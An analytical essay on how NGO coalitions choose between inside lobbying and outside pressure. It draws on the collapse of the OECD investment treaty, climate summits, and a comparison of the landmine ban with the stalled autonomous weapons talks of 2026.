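A coalition that has agreed on a demand must then decide how to press it. Inside lobbying means dealing directly with diplomats and officials, mainly by giving them expertise, draft wording or information about what affected people want. Outside pressure means trying to influence governments indirectly, through the press, campaigns and protest.

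Many researchers and officials think inside lobbying works better. The survey by Tallberg and colleagues seems to support them, since NGOs that mobilised public opinion at the UN reported no more influence than others. But NGOs sometimes go public for reasons other than changing a UN decision, and a campaign can change a decision without anybody at the UN knowing where the pressure came from.

### Why some NGOs go public

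In *Advocacy Strategies in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg studied how NGOs choose their tactics. They used the same telephone survey of NGOs at the UN and the same 19 interviews with officials as Tallberg and colleagues' study of influence.

Each NGO said how commonly it used seven tactics. The three outside tactics were using news media, using social media, and running campaigns, protests or events. The four inside tactics were supplying policy expertise, passing on the views of the people they represented, providing money or materials, and meeting UN or government representatives. About 70% of the NGOs commonly used at least one inside tactic and at least one outside tactic.

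The researchers then gave each NGO a score for inside tactics minus its score for outside tactics. The resulting scores ran from about −2.6 to 3.0, and a positive score meant the NGO leaned more towards inside tactics than average. The Rutgers World Population Foundation, which gets most of its money from the Dutch government, scored 1.4. EDUCO, a charity with mainly individual donors, scored −0.9.

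Dellmuth and Tallberg expected NGOs to lean inside if they mainly wanted influence, but less so if they lived on members' money. They asked how often each NGO tried to influence UN policy, from 1 (never) to 4 (very often), and whether it had received membership fees in the past two years. About 60% had. The main regression covers 190 NGOs and takes account of staff numbers, access and the kind of policy an NGO worked on. Going from "never" to "very often" is three steps, which changes the score as follows:

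- NGOs without membership fees: 3 × 0.470 = 1.41 points towards inside lobbying
- NGOs with membership fees: 3 × (0.470 − 0.366) = 0.31 points

Only the figure for NGOs without fees is statistically significant. Among NGOs that sought influence very often, those with fees leaned about 0.7 points further towards outside tactics than similar NGOs without fees.

The researchers attribute this to paying supporters, who want to see their organisation at work. They can see a march or a newspaper interview, but not a meeting about one paragraph of a draft. An organisation therefore chooses its tactics partly to survive. Several officials had the same impression, and one at the UN described the crucial goal as "visibility that leads to funding".

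The evidence for this explanation is only moderately strong. Dellmuth and Tallberg call the difference between the two groups significant at the 5% level, but they report a probability of 7.4% in the text, which would miss that threshold. The figures in their table imply about 4%. NGOs that collected fees were also only slightly more likely than those that didn't to say that they often sought visibility (63% against 60%). Dellmuth and Tallberg also counted NGOs that collected a small amount in fees the same as those that would close without them.

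An NGO's tactics were also associated with its access to the UN. The model predicts a score of about −0.35 for an NGO with no opportunities to get involved there and 0.20 for one with many. Staff numbers made no difference, which contradicts the common idea that protest is mainly for groups that cannot afford lobbyists.

This evidence doesn't measure which tactic works, but it suggests caution about the finding that public mobilisation had no effect at the UN. If some NGOs campaign partly to keep their members, comparing all campaigning NGOs with the rest will understate what a campaign designed to influence governments can achieve. AI research institutes without members are freer to lobby quietly, although their funders may also want visible results.

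### Two routes from a campaign to a negotiation

The best-known account of outside pressure is the "boomerang" model, which the political scientists Keck and Sikkink set out in 1998. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it. In an invented AI example, it would work like this:

1. Welfare claimants ask their government to stop using faulty software that cuts off benefits, and it ignores them.
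2. They ask NGOs in other countries for help.
3. Those NGOs persuade their own governments, or an international institution, to take up the case.
4. The foreign governments or the institution put pressure on the government that ignored the claimants.

Researchers often applied the model to groups in poor countries that needed help from NGOs in rich ones. That pattern has become less typical, according to E-International Relations, which draws on a 2022 book. Vietnamese NGOs changed the policies of international HIV donors by lobbying them directly. Groups in Brazil drew international attention to oil industry pollution before any foreign NGO joined them. Some governments have also cut off foreign funding for local groups, which makes it harder for those groups to find partners abroad.

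Campaigns can also start at the international level. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse" boomerang, in which international NGOs that cannot get a policy through internationally take their campaign through the local level and back to the international level.

The other main route is through national governments. Diplomats negotiate on instructions from their capitals, so a campaign that persuades a minister or parliament can change what the country's delegation says. Dellmuth and Tallberg note that public opinion affects international organisations mostly by changing the positions of member governments.

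This route has limits. Busby (2015), in *The fracturing of the climate network*, argues that governments respond most when their leaders already sympathise with a cause and its supporters matter politically at home. If leaders oppose the cause and the request is expensive, campaigners have little leverage. Busby thought few places outside Europe had enough politically relevant supporters of climate action.

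A survey of influence inside UN bodies can easily miss both routes. A national group that changes its own government's instructions may never deal with the UN, so it would not appear on the lists that Tallberg and colleagues used. Diplomats in New York would receive the new instructions but might not know who had lobbied for them. *What Role for Non-State Actors in the New Climate Governance?* (Hadden, 2016) also called for more research on how NGOs affect national climate policy, after two reviewers doubted how much NGOs influenced the UN talks.

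### The investment treaty that governments abandoned

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment is probably the clearest case in which outside pressure helped stop a treaty. The OECD, then a group of 29 mostly rich countries, began negotiating it in 1995. Its members wanted binding rules that would open their economies further to foreign investors, and the draft would have let investors bring claims directly against governments.

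The negotiators of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment met in private. Then Tony Clarke of the Polaris Institute in Canada obtained a leaked draft, added comments and emailed it to NGOs around the world, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The campaign group Public Citizen wrote that information had been almost impossible to get before the leak. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, disputes that the talks were secret, because the OECD had held conferences and published papers on them, but concedes that these were unlikely to reach a large audience.

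| Date | Among governments | Among campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Talks begin, with open disagreements from the start | A few NGOs take an interest and meet officials in December 1996 |
| 1997 | Ministers miss their deadline and extend it by a year | A leaked draft circulates, and a version goes online in August |
| October 1997 | A French delegate calls the draft "a reasonable agreement" | More than 40 NGOs meet the negotiators and leave dissatisfied |
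| February 1998 | The French government turns cautious | Protesters demonstrate in Paris |
| Spring 1998 | Ministers announce a six-month pause | Critics send hundreds of submissions to an Australian inquiry |
| October 1998 | France withdraws | |
| December 1998 | The talks end without a treaty | |

The campaign worked largely through national politics. In Australia, a parliamentary committee received 792 submissions to an inquiry it advertised in mid-March 1998 and closed to submissions at the end of April. The great majority opposed the treaty or raised concerns about it. In France, a government-appointed commission consulted NGOs, trade unions and business. It found that the draft threatened national sovereignty and set seven conditions for continuing, including that only states should be able to bring claims. The prime minister then called the treaty "unreformable" and pulled France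 out.

The main rival explanation is that the governments were already too divided to agree. The United States wanted tighter limits on exceptions for cultural industries and for regional groups such as the European Community. The Europeans wanted to stop the United States from applying its sanctions laws to foreign companies, and they wanted the agreement to bind American states as well as the federal government. Each side came to doubt that it would get what it wanted, and governments kept adding exceptions for themselves. France's objection over culture was also old, as Sforza (1998) points out in *Cultural Preservation or Vulgar Protectionism?*

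The timing gives this explanation some support, because the talks had missed their first deadline before the campaign had much effect. In *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a briefing for the US Congress, Jackson (1999) attributed both the NGOs' opposition and the ministers' decision to postpone the talks to dissatisfaction with the treaty's provisions. The campaigners and the ministers may therefore have been reacting to the same draft.

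Henderson believed that the internal difficulties probably did more than the campaign to water the treaty down, but that the campaign still played a large part in its failure. The NGOs turned a technical text into a political issue, which led politicians to question a commitment they had barely noticed. Henderson had been a senior OECD official, supported freer investment and thought many of the NGOs' arguments were worthless. These views might have made him too ready to blame campaigners, but he also put much of the blame on governments.

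The campaign also changed the text before the talks collapsed. Later drafts included wording to stop governments from lowering environmental and social standards to attract investors, and to protect their right to regulate. Henderson credits these changes largely to NGOs, though some national officials wanted them too. The changes did not satisfy opponents, many of whom rejected the treaty altogether, and they worried business groups, which were already losing interest. The NGOs seem to have both changed the negotiation and stopped it, although *Navigating Power* (Duran 2026) describes them as having stopped it instead of changing it.

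The campaign probably stopped governments from signing a weak treaty full of exceptions. By 1998 such a treaty offered them little economic gain, and the campaign had made signing it politically damaging. This conclusion depends on a judgement about what divided governments would have done without the campaign.

The victory was not final. France wanted new talks at the WTO, and *European Commission's Hall of Shame*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that the European Commission set out to build a similar agreement there step by step. Campaigners who block a treaty in one forum may have to fight it again in another.

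### Insiders and protesters at the Copenhagen climate summit

Climate campaigners wanted governments to adopt an agreement, which is harder than stopping one. At the 2009 summit in Copenhagen, they split into two networks. The Climate Action Network, with some 700 NGOs in more than 90 countries, worked mainly inside the talks, lobbying delegates and basing its demands on climate science. Climate Justice Now! brought together groups concerned with poverty, Indigenous peoples and global inequality, and some of its members had disrupted WTO meetings before.

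Hadden's *Networks in Contention* found that the two sides rarely communicated or coordinated. On the day of the main march, nearly 100,000 people walked peacefully towards the conference centre. About 2,000 others formed a separate bloc. A few of them broke windows, and the police arrested more than 700 people. Some groups had also threatened to take over the talks.

The secretariat responded by banning almost all observers from the venue for the final three days. The ban kept out lobbyists as well as protesters, when access would have been most useful to the lobbyists. Security staff might have reduced the numbers anyway, because world leaders were coming and more than 10,000 activists were entitled to enter the building. The summit ended with a non-binding accord that was much weaker than campaigners had hoped.

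Busby reads Hadden's research as showing that the split left the movement less able to influence the talks. He calls the justice network's gains "pretty slim pickings": it persuaded a few governments, including Bolivia and Venezuela, to use its language, and moderate campaigners later adopted that language too.

However, the division among campaigners probably did not cause the weak accord. The financial crisis and a new US administration had made a binding treaty unlikely months earlier, and one would have needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Busby doubts that even a united movement could have prevented the move from binding targets to voluntary pledges. The clearest harm from the split was therefore the loss of access.

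Radical protest can help or harm insiders. Some sociologists describe a "radical flank effect", in which radicals make moderates look more reasonable to officials. Others find that radical tactics can provoke a backlash, as they did in Copenhagen. Busby suggests separating permitted marches from more disruptive action, because officials will probably react to them differently.

### "Loss and damage"

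Inside lobbying and outside pressure complemented each other better in the campaign on loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to, such as land lost to the sea. The 2015 Paris Agreement gave the subject its own article, which many NGOs had demanded.

*Exploring the framing power of NGOs in global climate politics* (Allan and Hadden, 2017) argues that NGOs gained influence by presenting loss and damage as a matter of justice. This framing brought more media coverage, which made it riskier for governments to leave the subject out. It also helped NGOs form alliances with one another and with vulnerable countries, which strengthened their bargaining. The paper does not claim that the campaign was sufficient to produce the article on loss and damage.

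It is right to be cautious about crediting NGOs with the demand for a climate loss and damage fund, because governments raised it long before they did. According to *Timeline*, a history of the issue (Gabbatiss, 2022), Vanuatu proposed a fund on behalf of small island states in 1991. Civil society groups began to join the call in 2008, and by 2012, 47 NGOs had signed an open letter asking for a mechanism to provide "compensation and rehabilitation".

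Inside lobbying and outside pressure combined at the 2013 UN climate talks in Warsaw. The G77, a group of developing countries negotiating alongside China, had proposed a loss and damage mechanism. When rich countries resisted it, the developing countries walked out of the negotiations on it. Mulenga reported in *NGOs at UN climate talks in Warsaw walk out* that more than 800 observers from NGOs and social movements left the conference soon afterwards. One of their leaders told Inter Press Service that they would mobilise citizens so that governments could not ignore them.

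Governments then settled the matter in an hour-long huddle around Fiji's negotiator, who spoke for the G77, and the US negotiator. They created a weaker mechanism than developing countries wanted, and the Climate Action Network welcomed it. The NGOs' walkout drew attention to the dispute, but the proposal was the G77's, and the G77 could withhold agreement. Its own walkout would quite possibly have been enough.

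In Paris, the negotiating text offered either a clause on liability and compensation or no mention of loss and damage. The United States and the island states compromised on a separate article for loss and damage, with an accompanying decision that ruled out using it as a basis for legal liability. The NGOs won the article but not the compensation, and governments did not agree to set up a funding mechanism until more than thirty years after Vanuatu's first proposal.

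The choice of words may explain part of the result, along with the persistence of the island states. *Framing Climate Change Loss and Damage in UNFCCC Negotiations* (Vanhala and Hestbaek, 2016) examines how ambiguity helped "loss and damage" gain acceptance even though powerful states had opposed it. Governments that disagreed about compensation could all accept the term because each could read it differently. NGOs may still have made it harder for governments to drop the article, which would be a real but limited influence.

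Insiders can also apply outside pressure. At climate summits, the Climate Action Network gives mocking "Fossil" awards to governments it considers obstructive. It tends to choose those it thinks can be pressured and whose reputation might suffer, according to *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025). At the 2023 summit in Dubai, the European Union received an award for opposing the inclusion of loss and damage in talks on a new finance goal.

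### When does outside pressure help?

These cases suggest four conditions that affect whether an organisation should rely on inside lobbying, outside pressure or both.

Outside pressure seems to work better when governments are divided. Opponents of the investment treaty found governments that already had doubts, and climate NGOs had allies among the vulnerable countries. The evidence that division helps campaigners is fairly good, but it does not guarantee success, since governments were also divided in Copenhagen. Division also makes influence harder to prove, because divided governments may fail to agree even without a campaign.

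The second condition is whether the campaigners want to block an agreement or build one. Opponents of the investment treaty did not need an alternative text, and the talks effectively ended when France withdrew. NGOs that wanted an article on loss and damage needed wording that nearly 200 governments could accept. Consensus rules favour blockers, so there is a strong reason to expect this difference to matter. These cases are weaker evidence for it, because the negotiations also differed in subject, size and membership.

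Public concern matters too, but mainly where it reaches a government that could change its position. A huge march in Copenhagen had little visible effect on the accord, whereas the 1998 protests in Paris concerned French culture and came shortly before the French government changed its tone. This fits Busby's argument about politically relevant supporters, but the evidence is largely the timing of events in one country. The investment campaign also shows that people can come to care about a subject quickly, since few had heard of the treaty before the leak. A technical AI clause that attracts little public interest today could therefore still face a campaign later.

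Finally, campaigners who want to create something new probably need insiders who have wording ready when pressure is highest. In Warsaw, the G77 had already made its proposal when the walkouts drew attention to it, so governments had something to bargain over. This is the least certain of the four conditions because it is based mainly on one episode, in which the wording came from governments, and there is no comparable case to show what the same pressure would have achieved without a text.

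## Why did landmine campaigners win a treaty so much faster than campaigners against autonomous weapons?

Campaigners who want to ban a weapon need governments to adopt new rules, often against the wishes of powerful armies. Opponents of anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, formed a coalition in 1992, and 122 states signed a treaty banning the mines in December 1997. Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, formed their coalition in October 2012. Fourteen years later, on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start writing rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

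Both campaigns began in the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its consensus rule hindered both. Some organisations and people worked on both campaigns.

The gap looks smaller when counted from each weapon's first use. Armies had laid landmines in huge numbers since the Second World War, so the treaty came after half a century of casualties. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a ban before armies came to rely on them.

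### From field hospitals to a treaty

The six organisations that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) included Human Rights Watch; the Mines Advisory Group, which cleared mines; and Handicap International, which fitted artificial limbs. According to ICBL's *Why the Ban*, the founders had seen what mines did to communities and concluded that only a complete ban would help. Stricter rules on use would not have solved the problem, because a buried mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it.

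Surgeons at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the laws of war, had operated on mine victims for years. They published medical articles on how the blast drives soil and bone deep into the leg. Deminers knew which mines lay in which fields and how long they stayed active. Few governments kept records of people injured years after a war, so the campaign had information that diplomats could not easily get elsewhere. But campaigners also often repeated an estimate of about 110 million mines in the ground, which later surveys suggested was far too high.

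France asked for a review of the weapons convention in 1993, after pressure from Handicap International. The review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. Delegates discussed undetectable mines, limits on transfers, and how long unmarked mines could stay active, but they could not get a ban onto the agenda. In May 1996 they adopted a protocol that restricted some mines and let armies keep using the rest.

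Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. This was a change of forum, in which supporters moved the negotiation from a blocked body to one with different members or rules. Governments that wanted to keep their mines could stay away, but they could no longer block a treaty among the others.

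Austria wrote the draft treaty. A core group that also included Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland recruited more governments, while campaigners lobbied ministers and parliaments at home. The final negotiation took less than three weeks in Oslo in September 1997. Its rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if governments could not agree. The ICBL could attend and speak but not vote. In the earlier talks, most working sessions had been closed to it.

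The United States came to Oslo with several demands, including an exception for mines in Korea and the option of a nine-year delay. Campaigners urged governments to accept no exceptions, and the core group held firm. The United States announced that it would not sign, and the other governments adopted the treaty the next day without a vote. If the talks had required consensus, the United States could have insisted on its exceptions or blocked the treaty.

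### Did states give up anything they needed?

The political scientist Richard Price gave the best-known account of the campaign's influence in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Price argued that campaigners changed what governments thought their interests were, in four ways:

- They publicised information that turned scattered injuries into an international problem.
- They built networks that included sympathetic officials as well as other organisations.
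- They attached the new ban to rules that governments already accepted, especially the rule that weapons must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Price called this grafting.
- They made governments justify in public why they still needed mines, so that defenders of the weapon had to prove their case.

As more governments renounced mines, the remaining ones had to explain why they had not. On this account, other states helped campaigners put pressure on the holdouts.

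The main objection is that states gave up a weapon they barely needed. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines* quotes the ICRC's 1996 conclusion that mines had "limited military utility". The pattern of states that stayed out of the treaty fits this objection. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, and several of these have a hostile neighbour across a land border. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not join until 2012.

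Campaigners helped convince governments that mines had little military use. The ICRC reached that conclusion from a retired British brigadier's study of 26 conflicts. In April 1996, American campaigners published an open letter in which 15 retired US commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, called a ban militarily responsible. Ministers could cite these officers when their own armies objected. Greece and Turkey joined the treaty together in 2003 despite a long history of tension, so a difficult border did not always keep a state out.

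The ban on blinding lasers is a useful test of the two explanations. In October 1995, the same Vienna conference that could not agree on landmines adopted by consensus a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had used these weapons in a war, so there were no war victims to photograph, and nobody had to move the negotiations to another forum. The major powers had little use for the weapons, and the US Defense Department had renounced them a few weeks earlier, so the consensus rule did not prevent a ban.

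Low military value did make a landmine ban possible, but it does not explain why governments adopted a complete ban in 1997, only a year after adopting much weaker restrictions. The military value of mines hardly changed in that year. However, the negotiations had moved to a different forum, and mines had become politically harder to defend.

### How established organisations kept autonomous weapons off the agenda

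A new cause usually needs support from established organisations before governments hear much about it. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) notes that since the early 1990s campaigners had overlooked at least as many comparable weapons as had been banned. It argues that which causes campaigners take up depends heavily on the best-connected organisations in a network. Smaller groups and donors look to these organisations to judge which causes are serious, so if two or three of them refuse a cause, it can be left without allies.

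Academics who worked on robotics and ethics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, but the large humanitarian organisations declined to take up autonomous weapons. They argued that civilians faced far more serious threats and that nobody had yet developed or deployed the weapons. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter recalls one of them saying, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In spring 2011, no NGO formally had autonomous weapons on its agenda.

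Late that year, the president of the ICRC raised the ethical problems of autonomous weapons in a speech. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013.

The weapons had not changed much in that month, which supports Carpenter's explanation. American drone strikes had become much more controversial by 2012, and this might also have made the large organisations more interested, but it would not easily explain why so many joined within weeks of Human Rights Watch. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the campaign is one of many cases in Carpenter's later book, so the argument does not depend on this episode alone.

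Established organisations also brought habits from earlier campaigns. Several leaders of the new campaign had worked on landmines or on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the new campaign with those on landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that it had copied earlier successes instead of adapting to autonomous weapons, and that it was unlikely to get a binding agreement through the weapons convention.

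### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments took up the subject quickly. In November 2013, a year after the Human Rights Watch report, the members of the weapons convention agreed to discuss it, and they held their first expert meeting in May 2014. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017.

After that, progress was slow. In 2018, governments agreed to continue the talks with no clear objective and less meeting time. Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) blamed the consensus rule. The next year, a draft proposed two more years of work towards "a framework". Human Rights Watch (2019) warned that states that wanted a treaty would leave the talks and pursue one elsewhere with the campaign.

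Campaigners against autonomous weapons did not leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When its December 2021 review conference also failed to start negotiations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of holding the majority hostage. Amnesty International UK called for a process outside the convention, like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The experts' 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations, and the campaign described the convention as deadlocked.

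In 2023, the convention's members gave the experts three years to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The wording avoided any commitment to negotiate. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had just called for a finished legal instrument by 2026, and Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the outcome did not meet that call.

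Campaigners against landmines left the weapons convention after only one failed review conference, and campaigners against cluster munitions did the same ten years later, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had stayed through two review cycles by the end of 2021. The pandemic partly explains the delay because it disrupted meetings, but the talks had stalled before it began.

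Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by vote. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution, in 2024, set up informal talks in New York that were also open to states outside the weapons convention. Stop Killer Robots (2024) welcomed a forum where states could not abuse the consensus rule, but complained that some governments had weakened the resolution so that it did not start treaty negotiations.

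The UN General Assembly could have started treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the final conference. In 2016 it set up the negotiations that produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

### What governments decided in November 2026

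The experts finished their "elements" on 4 September 2026. By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Under the voting rule used at the Oslo landmine talks, five states could not have blocked the others from adopting a treaty.

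The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 won the support of a clear majority that week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then became weaker:

| Time | What governments would do | What they would produce |
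|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
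| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" as well as to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International, a fund that supports work on such treaties, and clearly wanted a stronger result. But the successive drafts are specific and fit the final decision.

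That decision gives the experts two years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", the phrase governments had already used in 2023. A Japanese report based on the adopted document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), sets it beside the main proposals:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
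| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of members | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal that the conference discussed | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The experts meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027 to spell out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and consider whether those laws need further development. Their 2028 report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether governments should adopt it as a binding protocol, and they must agree on the report by consensus.

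The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update and states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also saw no proof that new legal limits were necessary, and thought autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. In *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, Nzuzi Esengo (2026) reports that Russia said existing law already covers the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol.

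The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The campaign had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

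The decision is a small advance on 2023, because the experts will now write an instrument rather than just a list of its elements. The deadline is also earlier than the United States wanted. But the campaign's main demand was a commitment to binding rules, and that commitment was weaker in the final draft than in any earlier one.

The elements leave out much of what campaigners wanted. Under them, states should limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and make it possible to deactivate a weapon where feasible. Responsibility for using a weapon also cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and it objected that the experts had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law.

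### What explains the difference?

| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands a year, many of them civilians | None before the ban | Hard to identify |
| Clarity of definition | An object that a person's presence sets off | A laser designed to blind permanently | A function that many kinds of weapon can have |
| Military value | Limited for most states | Very low | High |
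| Decision rule | Consensus until 1996, then a two-thirds majority if needed | Consensus | Consensus |
| Core group | Canada, Austria, Norway and others, with a date for signing | Sweden, with support from the ICRC | Austria and six others, without a separate treaty process |
| Change of forum | After one failed review conference | Not needed | Possible, but no treaty negotiation elsewhere yet |

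Victims helped landmine campaigners reach the public, but campaigners won the ban on blinding lasers without them. Victims of autonomous weapons are hard to identify even when the weapons are in use, because a survivor of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

Autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines. Governments can ban a mine as an object, but an army can add autonomy to a drone, a missile or a ship, sometimes by changing its software. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer argues that this requires a new diplomatic language, focused on human control instead of a type of weapon. Sauer makes this criticism as a member of one of the groups that founded the campaign against autonomous weapons.

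The military value of autonomous weapons probably matters most. Armies want weapons that react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Sauer also gives this as a reason regulation is difficult. This military value explains why the United States and Russia used the consensus rule to resist binding limits on autonomous weapons but let the ban on blinding lasers pass.

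It also makes a change of forum less attractive. The landmine treaty saved lives without the great powers because many countries where mines were killing people joined and could clear their own land. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave some of the most important developers free to continue. Its supporters would have to hope that it stigmatised the weapons enough to restrain states outside it, or that those states would join later.

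That is a good reason to keep the great powers in the talks, but a weaker reason to keep waiting for them under the consensus rule. Rosert and Sauer doubted in 2020 that the campaign could succeed in this forum, and the decision of 2026 supports their view, though it does not prove that an earlier move to another forum would have worked. Canada had the support of governments willing to pay for meetings, write a text and annoy Washington. Many states vote with Austria and its allies, but supporting a resolution is much easier than leading a treaty process or giving up a weapon.

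The landmine and autonomous weapons campaigns were more alike than their results. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists the main factors in success on security issues as uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had a good deal of all four, so these do not seem to be enough when major powers want the weapon and can block the decision.

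Landmine campaigners very probably put a complete ban on the international agenda, since governments had been discussing only restrictions. They also made it harder for governments to accept the exceptions the United States wanted in Oslo, though the core group might have refused them anyway. Canada decided to move the negotiations to a new forum, but it would have had far fewer governments to invite without the campaigns in their capitals. Without the campaign, governments would most likely have slowly tightened the 1996 protocol.

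The campaign against autonomous weapons probably caused the Geneva talks to begin several years earlier than they otherwise would have, though pressure also came from Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator who called for a halt to development in 2013. That year Article 36, a British organisation in the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments and the ICRC adopted. By March 2026, the draft in Geneva used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. This keeps the campaigners' idea, but "context appropriate" leaves armies more freedom to decide how much control is enough.

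In Betsill and Corell's terms, the campaign against autonomous weapons has had moderate influence, because it changed the process but has not yet won a commitment. There is little evidence that it changed the positions of the United States or Russia.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and had laid mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine, which had joined in 2006, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty lets a state leave six months after giving notice, but not while it is at war, so Ukraine's suspension has a much weaker legal basis than the five withdrawals.

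The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that the dangers of mines, which can stay active for decades, vastly outweigh their limited tactical advantages. The five governments knew these arguments when they joined the treaty, but their estimate of the threat later changed, and with it the value they placed on mines. The withdrawals therefore support the view that the ban depended partly on states not expecting to need the weapon.

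They also came at a bad time for other campaigns. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic guide to campaigning in difficult conditions, advises organisations to intensify their efforts and adapt their messages, partners and targets. After 2025, those efforts have to include defending old treaties as well as proposing new ones.

More than 150 states are still in the landmine treaty, and some of its results will outlast any withdrawal. Its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Finland destroyed about a million of these, and would need to make or buy new ones to lay minefields on the old scale. A ban on autonomous weapons might be easier to reverse. If the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, a state that left the ban might only need to change the software.

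## How much did access matter in the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN cybercrime convention?

Landmine campaigners could attend and speak at the Oslo talks, but moving to Oslo also changed the voting rule and which governments took part, so it is hard to tell how much access contributed. Two recent digital treaties offer another test. Governments excluded outside organisations from the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, but largely let them attend the negotiations on the UN Convention against Cybercrime. If access strongly affects influence, as the survey by Tallberg and colleagues suggests, civil society should have won more from the cybercrime talks.

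### How the AI drafting group closed

The Council of Europe began preparing for an AI treaty in 2019, with an advisory committee that let civil society, academics and companies join its working groups. In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to negotiate the text. The Council's 46 member states could vote in the new committee, while the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members took part without a vote.

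The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) dates the closed group's creation to a meeting on 21–23 September 2022, although it is often dated to January 2023. The committee gave the drafting to "potential Parties", meaning governments and the European Union. The United States, which is not a member of the Council, could therefore help write the treaty, but the Council's own Conference of International NGOs could not.

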